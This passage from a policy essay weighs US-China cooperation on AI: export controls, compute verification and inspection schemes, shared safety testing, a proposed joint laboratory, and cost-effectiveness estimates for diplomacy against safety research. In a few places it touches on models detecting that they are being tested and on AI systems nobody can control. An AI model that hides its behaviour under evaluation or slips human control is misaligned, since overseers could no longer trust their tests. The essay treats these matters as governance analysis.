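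China has begun to build its own controls. In October it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it lets foreigners keep using Chinese AI through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The rules could serve that purpose, but they would also give Beijing leverage similar to Washington's.

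These disputes stem from a wish on both sides to lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

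Bessent also said that this competition would not affect the understanding about military AI. That is plausible for promises that slow neither side down. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less sure about the relationship as a whole, and thought the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal would test it. MacCarthy and Schonander would protect the AI talks by keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of them. This may help the talks survive, but it also removes what each side most wants to bargain over, so such talks are unlikely to lead to limits on AI.

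### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

An American government that thinks China is racing will see little point in holding back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes a lack of secrecy around Chinese AI work, which is one sign that China is not racing.

China's behaviour over chips also supports this conclusion. A government that expected superintelligence within a couple of years, and thought it would decide who ruled the world, should want every H200 it could get. China seems to prefer building up its own chip industry, which makes more sense if it expects a long economic contest. Alternatively, Beijing may want superintelligence very much but be unwilling to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

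China's official plans focus on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no target date for AGI. Beijing has also sought AI partnerships with other countries, and Asia Times counted 28 partner countries after a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said he is aiming for AGI. Chinese companies also rent foreign computing power, which the new American controls are meant to stop. Their use of distillation shows how badly they want to keep up, although it works better for following a leader than for overtaking one.

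Most likely, some Chinese companies are racing and the central government is not, or not yet. This is only modestly reassuring for Washington, because the companies are close to the frontier and Beijing could therefore change its policy and start a serious national project within months. The evidence is a better guide to what China is doing now than to what it would do if American companies announced a breakthrough.

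Xi's calls for coordination are weak evidence of China's motives, because a country that fears losing control of AI would make them, and so would a country that is behind and wants its rival to slow down. Beijing could show that it fears losing control by accepting inspectors in its own data centres, since a government that wanted only to slow its rival would be reluctant to let them in.

### What inspectors could check

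An agreement to limit AI would probably limit computing power, because chips are physical objects and only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors would have four main things to look at:

| What they check | How | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count output at the factories, register each chip and spot-check where it is | Chips sold before the agreement, smuggling, unreported production |
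| Data centres | Satellite pictures, construction records and visits | Small sites inside ordinary buildings |
| Power use | Grid records and heat from cooling equipment | Reveals how hard the chips are working, but not on what |
| Declared training runs | Examine records and repeat parts of the run | Runs that nobody declared |

How well this works depends mainly on how large a training run the agreement forbids. In practice an H200 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, and needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. That gives these approximate figures:

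| Size of training run | Chips | Time needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | 10 months | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 1 month | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |

The largest run uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, and a rival's satellites would very probably find the site. But a thousand chips would fit in a warehouse. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations and, to enforce this, require governments to account for any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which compute at about the same speed as H200s. The limit is this low because a forbidden run would take years with 16 chips, as the table shows. Inspections would have to be very intrusive, since a cluster slightly above the limit fits in a cupboard.

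Better algorithms make a limit on computing power harder to enforce over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 4,400 in three years. Even if the two countries could enforce a limit by satellite at first, they would later need inspectors on the ground or have to lower the limit every year.

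In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check declared training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give its records to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer had broken the rules in 5% of the stretches, repeating 45 random stretches would have a 90% chance of catching it, so inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of a long run.

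This does not cover undeclared runs. It is also less useful if progress comes from work that does not look like training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which resembles answering customers' requests. An agreement that limited training but let companies run their models freely would leave a large gap.

Inspection also creates a risk of theft, because an inspector with enough access to verify what a model is learning may have enough to steal it. The dispute over distillation shows how seriously Washington takes copying. AI also has both of the features that Vaynman and Volpe identify as making a technology hard to inspect.

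More recent work tries to solve this with equipment that reports only whether a rule has been broken. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. If each approach missed a violation half the time, and the failures were independent, all six together would miss it less than 2% of the time. Real failures would be less independent, since a government planning to cheat would try to defeat all six at once. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them.

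The United States and China could probably verify a limit on the largest AI training runs within a few years if they started building the equipment now. A low limit, or a ban on certain kinds of research, would require much more intrusive inspection than either country has accepted for any technology.

### Six conditions for agreement

Dafoe suggested six conditions in 2018 that would make cooperation on powerful AI more likely. Both sides see a strong interest in it, they trust each other, they agree on what the terms should be, they can easily check compliance, a side that is cheated does not lose much, and neither has much reason to cheat. The results are very different for warnings and for limits:

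| Condition | Warning of incidents and sharing tests | Limiting the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shared interest | Yes, especially against criminals and terrorists | Doubtful while both want to lead |
| Trust | Little needed | Low |
| Agreement on terms | Partial, with no definition of an incident | None |
| Easy checking | Hardly needed | Possible for very large runs |
| Small loss if cheated | Yes | No, if a lead could be decisive |
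| Little reason to cheat | Mostly, though governments may hide embarrassing incidents | No |

Dafoe thought the terms of an agreement on AI would be harder to set and check than those for other technologies, and that each side would be more tempted to cheat and would lose more if the other cheated. He hoped that fear of a catastrophe would give both sides a strong interest in an agreement. He also saw an advantage in China and the West getting on better than the rivals in earlier arms races had.

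Both of those judgements need revising. Relations are now friendlier between the two leaders than between their governments. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Fear of AI has grown, and both governments now speak publicly of keeping AI under human control. But Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails suggests that fear of losing the AI race is still stronger in Washington.

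The condition about losses is the hardest to satisfy. Dafoe thought cooperation would be easier if a country that cheated needed a long time to gain an advantage. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, that time is getting shorter. A country that expelled the inspectors would still have all its chips and could resume training the same day. An agreement could lengthen the delay by keeping some chips in places where neither side could use them alone, but each government would then have to give up control of equipment it considers vital.

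### A modest proposal: sharing tests

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods meets most of the conditions. MacCarthy and Schonander argue for something very similar, a modest exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, with no negotiated bargain. For example, American and Chinese specialists could compare how they test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and how often their safeguards fail.

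Chinese experts have proposed a similar starting point. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse of AI by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses a Chinese or American model, so neither has much reason to mislead the other about how to prevent it. The same kind of shared interest led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate against nuclear proliferation.

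Some tests are dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid describes how to do it, and a developer can use that test to train a model to attack more effectively. The United States and China could still exchange general methods, such as how to stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, and keep the most sensitive test questions private.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent body with regular meetings and a narrow scope to keep such an exchange going. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when both sides find them useful.

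A channel for AI incidents could stop working during a political dispute, as military channels have. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

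The main objection to shared tests is that they don't change the race, since a company may still release a model that fails them. Supporters can reply that nobody can agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability without first agreeing how to measure it, so common tests would supply part of the terms that a stronger agreement needs. This reply is convincing only if the governments go on to negotiate limits, but MacCarthy and Schonander would not let the exchange they propose become such a negotiation.

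### An ambitious proposal: a joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build the most advanced AI together. Goldstein and Salib think AI disarmament is a "nonstarter" because giving up advanced AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

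Their alternative depends on another difference between AI and missiles: copying a model costs almost nothing. If the leader gives its rival a copy of every new model, neither has a lead, so neither has a reason to race. But a government could share one model and secretly build a better one.

Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a single laboratory that would be better than any other in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, and they suggest combining OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it so that it could hire the best researchers and acquire the most chips. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The countries would divide the computing power for running the models about equally, because the same model is worth much more to a country that can run 10,000 times as many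 copies.

Merging the two countries' laboratories would make it harder for either to get ahead in secret. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and hides 20 of them. If the countries only promise to share, each one's open laboratory has 80 units, four times as much as its secret project. If they pool their open computing power, the joint laboratory has 160 units, eight times as much as either secret project.

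But the secret project could start with the joint model and with researchers who knew how to build it, since each country would have both. If improving the model took a tenth of the computing power used to make it, the secret project would need 16 of its 20 units. The laboratory would reduce the advantage of cheating without removing it, so the two countries would still need to verify what happened to the chips outside the laboratory. This is the main objection to the proposal, because the laboratory is supposed to solve the problem of secret development.

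Goldstein and Salib also hope that the laboratory would be more careful than rivals in a race. But it could reassure both governments only while it stayed ahead of everyone else, including the American companies that had not joined. Unless the governments restrained those companies, the laboratory would have to work as fast as they did.

The proposal is also far from present policy. The United States would have to give up its advantage in chips to divide computing power equally, but it tightened its controls to protect that advantage in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American companies that accuse DeepSeek of copying their models would have to open their research to DeepSeek's staff. The laboratory would also need more trust, one of Dafoe's six conditions, than any limit on training would, and it would have to begin before the two countries had any experience of inspecting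 each other's AI.

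## What a little more cooperation is worth

A foundation or diplomat working on relations between the United States and China can usually hope only to make a modest agreement slightly more likely. Even that could be valuable if the danger is large enough, but the same money and people might achieve more in technical safety research or work on domestic laws.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

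People who compare good causes often judge a problem by its scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved by a given percentage increase in the resources spent on it. Neglectedness is how few resources people already spend on it. Neglectedness matters because one more person usually achieves less in a crowded field, where others have already taken the best opportunities.

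By this test, great-power war is a huge problem that is hard to reduce and far from neglected. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in American government, think tanks and universities work on the issues that matter most for preventing it. An earlier estimate put the number working on existential risks from AI at about 400. If each doubling of a field achieves the same amount, one more person adds about 32 times as much to a field of 400 as to a field of 13,000.

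Clare also guessed that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing one specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Conflict contributes to five dangers: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has invented yet. If it were the only cause of all five, and they were equally large, work on conflict would be at most half as effective as work on one of them. He concluded that most people should choose a specific risk unless they would be two or three times as effective working on conflict.

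These figures are about preventing war in general, whereas an agreement on AI tests or dangerous pathogens is a much narrower aim. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, found in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* that philanthropists spend little on the link between great-power rivalry and extreme risks. But its biggest concern was how hard it would be to make progress. States have strong reasons to compete, and some people within them have reasons to encourage it.

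### Putting a number on one project

The value of a project that promotes an agreement is roughly

*R* × *f* × *g* × *q*

- *R* is the total existential risk.
- *f* is the share of that risk due to rivalry, meaning the share that would disappear if the great powers were not rivals.
- *g* is the fraction of that share that the agreement would remove.
- *q* is how much more likely the project makes the agreement.

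The product of *R*, *f* and *g* measures how sensitive the future is to the agreement, and *q* measures leverage.

Suppose the total risk is 10%, rivalry accounts for 30% of it, and the agreement would remove 20% of that share. The agreement would then reduce existential risk by 0.6 percentage points. If a project makes the agreement 0.1 percentage points more likely, the project reduces existential risk by

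0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000006

or 6 in a million. These inputs are invented, but they show that a tiny change in probability can be worth a lot. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the project saves 48,000 lives on average. Some of the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price the project would be worth up to $240 million, even to someone who gives no weight to future generations.

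The inputs multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input that people are least sure about therefore has the most influence on the answer. Here is what happens when one input changes and the others stay as they were:

| Input | Low value | High value | Result, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk (*R*) | 1% | 30% | 0.6 to 18 |
| Share due to rivalry (*f*) | 5% | 60% | 1 to 12 |
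| Fraction removed (*g*) | 2% | 50% | 0.6 to 15 |
| Added probability (*q*) | 0.001% | 1% | 0.06 to 60 |

People disagree about *f*. Ord attributed about a tenth of existential risk to the prospect of great-power war, while Founders Pledge quotes a claim that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. These estimates differ by a factor of about five, but *q* could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The project reduces risk by 1 in 10 billion if every input takes its low value, and by 9 in 10,000 if every input takes its high value. A single figure for the value of cooperation, given without a range, therefore leaves out most of what matters.

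The inputs also depend on each other, because the agreements that would remove the most risk are usually the hardest to reach. Suppose a hotline for AI accidents would remove 1% of the risk from rivalry, and a project could make the hotline one percentage point more likely. Strict limits on training runs would remove 40%, but the same effort could make them only 0.01 percentage points more likely. With *R* and *f* as before, working on the hotline is worth 3 in a million and working on the limits is worth 1.2 in a million. Modest agreements can therefore be better targets than ambitious ones, even for someone who cares only about existential risk.

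### Whether a small step does anything

The formula assumes that an agreement either happens or doesn't. Cooperation can also grow by degrees, and then the value of a little more depends on how the benefit grows with it. Let *c* be the level of cooperation, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the benefit grows steadily, each step removes the same amount of risk. If it grows with diminishing returns, early steps remove more risk than later ones. For example, the first hotline prevents more misunderstandings than the fifth. If there is a threshold, cooperation achieves nothing until it reaches a certain level, which may be the case for a ban on a pathogen that any capable country could release.

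The table shows the share of the full benefit that each step adds. The steady benefit is *c*, the diminishing one is 1 − (1 − *c*)², and the threshold is 0.65.

| Step in cooperation | Steady | Diminishing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 1% | 0% |

A little more cooperation is especially valuable if relations are poor and each further step brings less benefit than the last. But it seems to be worth nothing if the benefit comes only after cooperation passes a threshold far above its present level. Several of the race models have thresholds of this kind, such as the point at which a mutual pause becomes stable.

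But nobody knows where the real threshold is. Suppose cooperation is now at 0.2 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between there and 1. A step of 0.01 then has a 1.25% chance of crossing the threshold and bringing the full benefit, and otherwise it brings nothing. On average, the step brings 1.25% of the full benefit, slightly more than the 1% it would bring if the benefit rose in proportion to cooperation.

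Voting works the same way. In an election with a million other voters, one more vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If every split is equally likely, the chance of a tie is about one in a million. If electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of a million people, the total at stake is $100 million, so a vote for that candidate is worth about $100 on average.

A small increase in cooperation can have value even when everyone knows the threshold, because nobody knows what other people and events will do. Suppose an agreement needs a cooperation level of 0.8, and other people's efforts will leave it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, with every level equally likely. An extra 0.01 then has about a 1.4% chance of securing the agreement. It has no value if cooperation is certain to stay below 0.5. So small gains matter unless good evidence shows that the threshold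 is out of reach.

### What would make other efforts better

The same formula works for technical safety research and domestic regulation, with different meanings for the letters. For technical research, *f* is the share of existential risk that comes from AI systems nobody can control, *g* is the fraction of that risk that a reliable method would remove, and *q* is how much a project raises the chance that researchers find the method in time. For regulation, *f* is the share of existential risk that comes from careless companies in one country, *g* is the fraction of that risk that a law would remove, and *q* is how much a project raises the chance that the law passes.

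With invented values for *f* and *g*, and a total risk of 10% as before, the last column shows how much each project must achieve to be worth 6 in a million:

| Effort | Share of risk (*f*) | Fraction removed (*g*) | Added probability needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between great powers | 30% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Technical safety research | 50% | 40% | 0.03% |
| Domestic regulation | 40% | 10% | 0.15% |

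The shares add up to more than 100% because one disaster can have several causes.

On these numbers, technical research is the better use of a given budget if it raises the chance of solving the problem by more than 0.3 times as much as the same budget would raise the chance of an agreement. This is plausible if researchers are close to a method that developers can adopt cheaply, but much less so if the problem will take twenty years to solve and superintelligence is two years away. The advantage also shrinks if AI turns out to be easy to control. With an *f* of 10%, technical research needs a *q* of 0.15%, more than the agreement does.

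A domestic law removes a smaller fraction of the danger because foreign companies could still take the risks it prevents at home. But it needs no foreign government's consent, so a campaign of the same size may raise its chances much more. If a law would also lead China to adopt similar rules, *g* might rise from 10% to 30%, and the campaign would need to add only 0.05 percentage points to the law's chances. Regulation could therefore be more effective than diplomacy if American companies cause much of the danger, or if other countries are likely to copy American rules.

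An agreement is the better option if rivalry causes much of the risk, neither country can slow down for long alone, and diplomacy still offers easy ways to make progress. A strong case for cooperation depends on the third condition as much as the first two.

### Efforts that depend on each other

These comparisons consider each effort with the others held fixed, but in practice the efforts depend on each other. Negotiators need safety researchers to tell them which systems are dangerous and how to test for them. Researchers may need an agreement that gives them time to finish their work, or that makes every developer adopt a safe but expensive method.

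Suppose a safe outcome requires both a reliable method of control and enough restraint to use it. If the chance of the method is 30% and the chance of restraint, given the method, is 20%, the chance of a safe outcome is 6%. Different improvements then have these effects:

| Chance of a method | Chance of restraint | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% |
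| 40% | 30% | 12% |

Raising the chance of a method by ten points adds 2 points to the chance of safety, and raising the chance of restraint by ten points adds 3. Doing both adds 6, more than the sum of the separate gains. Restraint has the larger effect here because it is the less likely of the two. Research can also make diplomacy more valuable. If it later raised the chance of a method to 60%, ten more points of restraint would add 6 points instead of 3.

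Technical safety research and work on cooperation are substitutes if either would be enough alone. A method of building safe AI that had no drawbacks would make most agreements on AI safety unnecessary, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would make it less urgent to find a way to control it. Few researchers expect either to come soon, so for now the two kinds of work probably help each other. In *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, Founders Pledge recommended funding both technical research and coordination between major players, along with government capacity and resilience to disasters.

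### Where the money goes

Spending is much more lopsided than that advice. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expected to give a combined $1.85 billion or so in 2026, though that total counts some money twice and includes policy work.

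This growth weakens Clare's comparison of 13,000 people with 400. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 of them. One more person would then add only about three times as much to AI safety as to preventing great-power war, instead of 32 times.

Unofficial talks between rival countries' experts, known as Track II dialogues, receive far less funding. The participants are usually researchers and retired officials who report back to people in power. According to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a session costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for the venue and for briefings before and after. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million to a new alignment research organisation. The same amount would pay for about 800 sessions at $200,000 each.

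Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) describes a fund that gave $1.68 million to ten projects that year. Six of the grants, worth about $930,000, went to dialogues or to spreading their results. The largest two were $250,000 each. One launched nuclear weapons talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts, and the other paid for AI talks between the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are not rivals.

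Other funders have begun to spend more on cooperation over AI. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation planned to give around $100 million in 2026. One of the foundation's main aims is cooperation in Asia, including China, but it also funds safety and governance work in Europe and doesn't publish how it divides the money. Cooperation may therefore be less neglected than the Founders Pledge grants suggest.

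Money may not be the main thing dialogues lack. The Founders Pledge fund still had about $7.5 million in December 2025, more than four times what it had granted that year, although much of that money arrived late in the year. American and Chinese experts already meet unofficially to discuss AI, and Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a grant meant to make such talks more effective. Once several dialogues exist, getting their conclusions to officials may achieve more than starting another.

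Funding for nuclear security has fallen while funding for AI safety has risen. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a $100 million programme between 2015 and 2020, following $460 million over the previous three decades. The foundation then made $30 million of final grants and left the field. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, MacArthur's board saw significant evidence that its grants had made a difference, but no longer saw a "line of sight" to its goal of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. That goal was never likely to be met, so the decision to leave is poor evidence that the grants achieved little.

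A group of funders has since tried to fill part of the gap. Their first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and they funded 12 projects with a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Some of the rejected projects were probably good, so an extra dollar for nuclear security probably does more now than it did when MacArthur was giving.

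### What unofficial dialogues have achieved

The best-studied example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Martin, 2022) examines whether it helped persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences in 1972. American scientists had come to think such defences would lead each side to build more missiles and would give an advantage to whoever struck first. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with the Americans. Some of the Soviet scientists could reach the country's top leaders through their colleagues and superiors.

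There is much less evidence about what happened next. Martin thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have already decided that missile defences would not work, so they would have accepted a limit anyway. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, in which case the scientists' arguments could have been crucial. Even if Pugwash was decisive, it is uncertain how much the treaty changed what the two countries built.

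Martin chose Pugwash because it was likely to be a success, on the theory that a few large successes account for most of the value of such work. Studying a likely success is a reasonable way to learn how much a dialogue can achieve, but the value of another dialogue also depends on how often dialogues fail. Suppose a series of ten sessions costs $2 million, one series in 100 leads to an important agreement, and half of those agreements would have happened anyway. Each series then adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an agreement, or 0.1 points per $400,000. If only one series in 10,000 succeeds, 0.1 points costs $40 million. Few formal evaluations of dialogues exist, so nobody can say which figure is closer.

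Technical research could fall anywhere in the same range. If $5 billion over five years raised the chance of solving the control problem in time by 20 percentage points, the 0.03 points in the comparison above would cost $7.5 million on average. That is much more than $400,000 and much less than $40 million, so which of the two efforts ranks higher depends on a success rate that nobody has measured.

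Dialogues can also be useful without producing an agreement. A former American official told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea and shared their concern through unofficial talks. The message reached the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of misunderstanding that could start a war, and passing on the warning took very little effort.

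Statistical evidence adds little. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt that suggests unofficial talks make official mediation about 1.2 times as effective, but calls this weak evidence. Governments that already want to settle a dispute may be more likely to permit unofficial talks, so the talks might accompany success without causing it.

*The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (ORS Impact, 2015) is a fuller review, covering 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years. The evaluators concluded that the foundation had helped advocates, researchers and funders work together, and that this contributed to American approval of the New START treaty in 2010. They relied heavily on 35 interviews, and 26 of the interviewees were grantees, funders, or the foundation's own staff and advisers. They also chose not to judge the programme simply by whether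 it succeeded or failed.

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed. Unless the campaign won over at least seven senators, the treaty would have passed without it. If the whole $24.7 million raised the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, each point cost about $5 million, and 0.1 points cost about $500,000. But the two governments had already negotiated that treaty. The same money would probably do much less for an AI agreement that they have not begun to draft.

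Evidence that foundations succeed in spreading their ideas is "often fragmentary", according to a Wilson Center publication. This is partly because influence is hard to trace. When an official adopts an idea from a dialogue, the official and the participants may not know whether someone else would have suggested it a month later.

### Better relations or one good agreement

In his 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared two ways of trying to improve the long-term future. Targeted attempts aim at a particular challenge, while broad attempts "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*). Improving relations between the United States and China in general is a fairly broad effort, and negotiating a limit on AI training runs is a targeted one.

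A common argument for broad efforts is that they seem to have worked better in the past. People in 1800 could not have prepared for nuclear weapons, but they could improve education, science and government, which left later generations better able to deal with those weapons. Better relations between great powers could similarly reduce dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

The argument is weaker when people can already see the danger and have little time. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to spend time on goodwill that takes decades to build. The record may also make broad reforms look more effective than they are, because people forget the many that failed. And some targeted efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done extremely well.

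In the formula, better relations would reduce more of the risk from rivalry than any single agreement, but one project can do very little to improve relations. Suppose good relations would remove 60% of that risk and an agreement on AI would remove 20%. Working on relations is then better only if a project can raise the chance of good relations by more than a third as much as it could raise the chance of the agreement. That would be hard for an outsider, but it may be easier for a president or a foreign minister, who can change the whole relationship with a few decisions.

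### When an effort might do harm

So far every project has made things better or had no effect. An agreement could also increase existential risk, for example by helping a tyranny to become permanent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it removes 20% of the risk from rivalry and a 20% chance that it adds 10%. The average reduction is then

0.8 × 20% − 0.2 × 10% = 14%

and the project's value falls from 6 to 4.2 in a million. The possible harm would have to reach 80% of the risk from rivalry before it cancelled out the benefit. For a hotline this is almost inconceivable, but for a powerful world authority it is a serious possibility.

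The project can also make a good agreement less likely. Founders Pledge warns that Chinese officials may see a dialogue as a foreign attempt to influence them, that participants may spread false information, and that badly run talks can interfere with official ones. If one side used a dialogue to exaggerate its AI capabilities, the other might race harder.

This danger reduces a project's value much more than a modest chance that the agreement is bad does. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of making an agreement 0.1 points more likely and a 45% chance of making it 0.1 points less likely. The average gain is only 0.01 points, so the project's value falls by nine tenths, to 0.6 in a million. If the chances are reversed, the project does harm on average, however valuable the agreement would be.

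Clare thinks that foreign policy advisers often face this problem, because researchers disagree even about when deterrence works and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. He therefore recommends improving decisions case by case instead of campaigning for one general policy. Organisers of dialogues can reduce the danger by keeping their governments informed, asking for evidence of surprising claims, and avoiding subjects where an exchange could spread dangerous capabilities.

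Technical research and regulation can backfire too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to behave as they want, began partly as safety research, but it also made models much more useful, which helped attract money into the race. A badly written law could slow careful companies more than careless ones. If technical research had the same 55% chance of helping and 45% chance of doing equal harm, its value would also fall by nine tenths, and it would rank the same against diplomacy.
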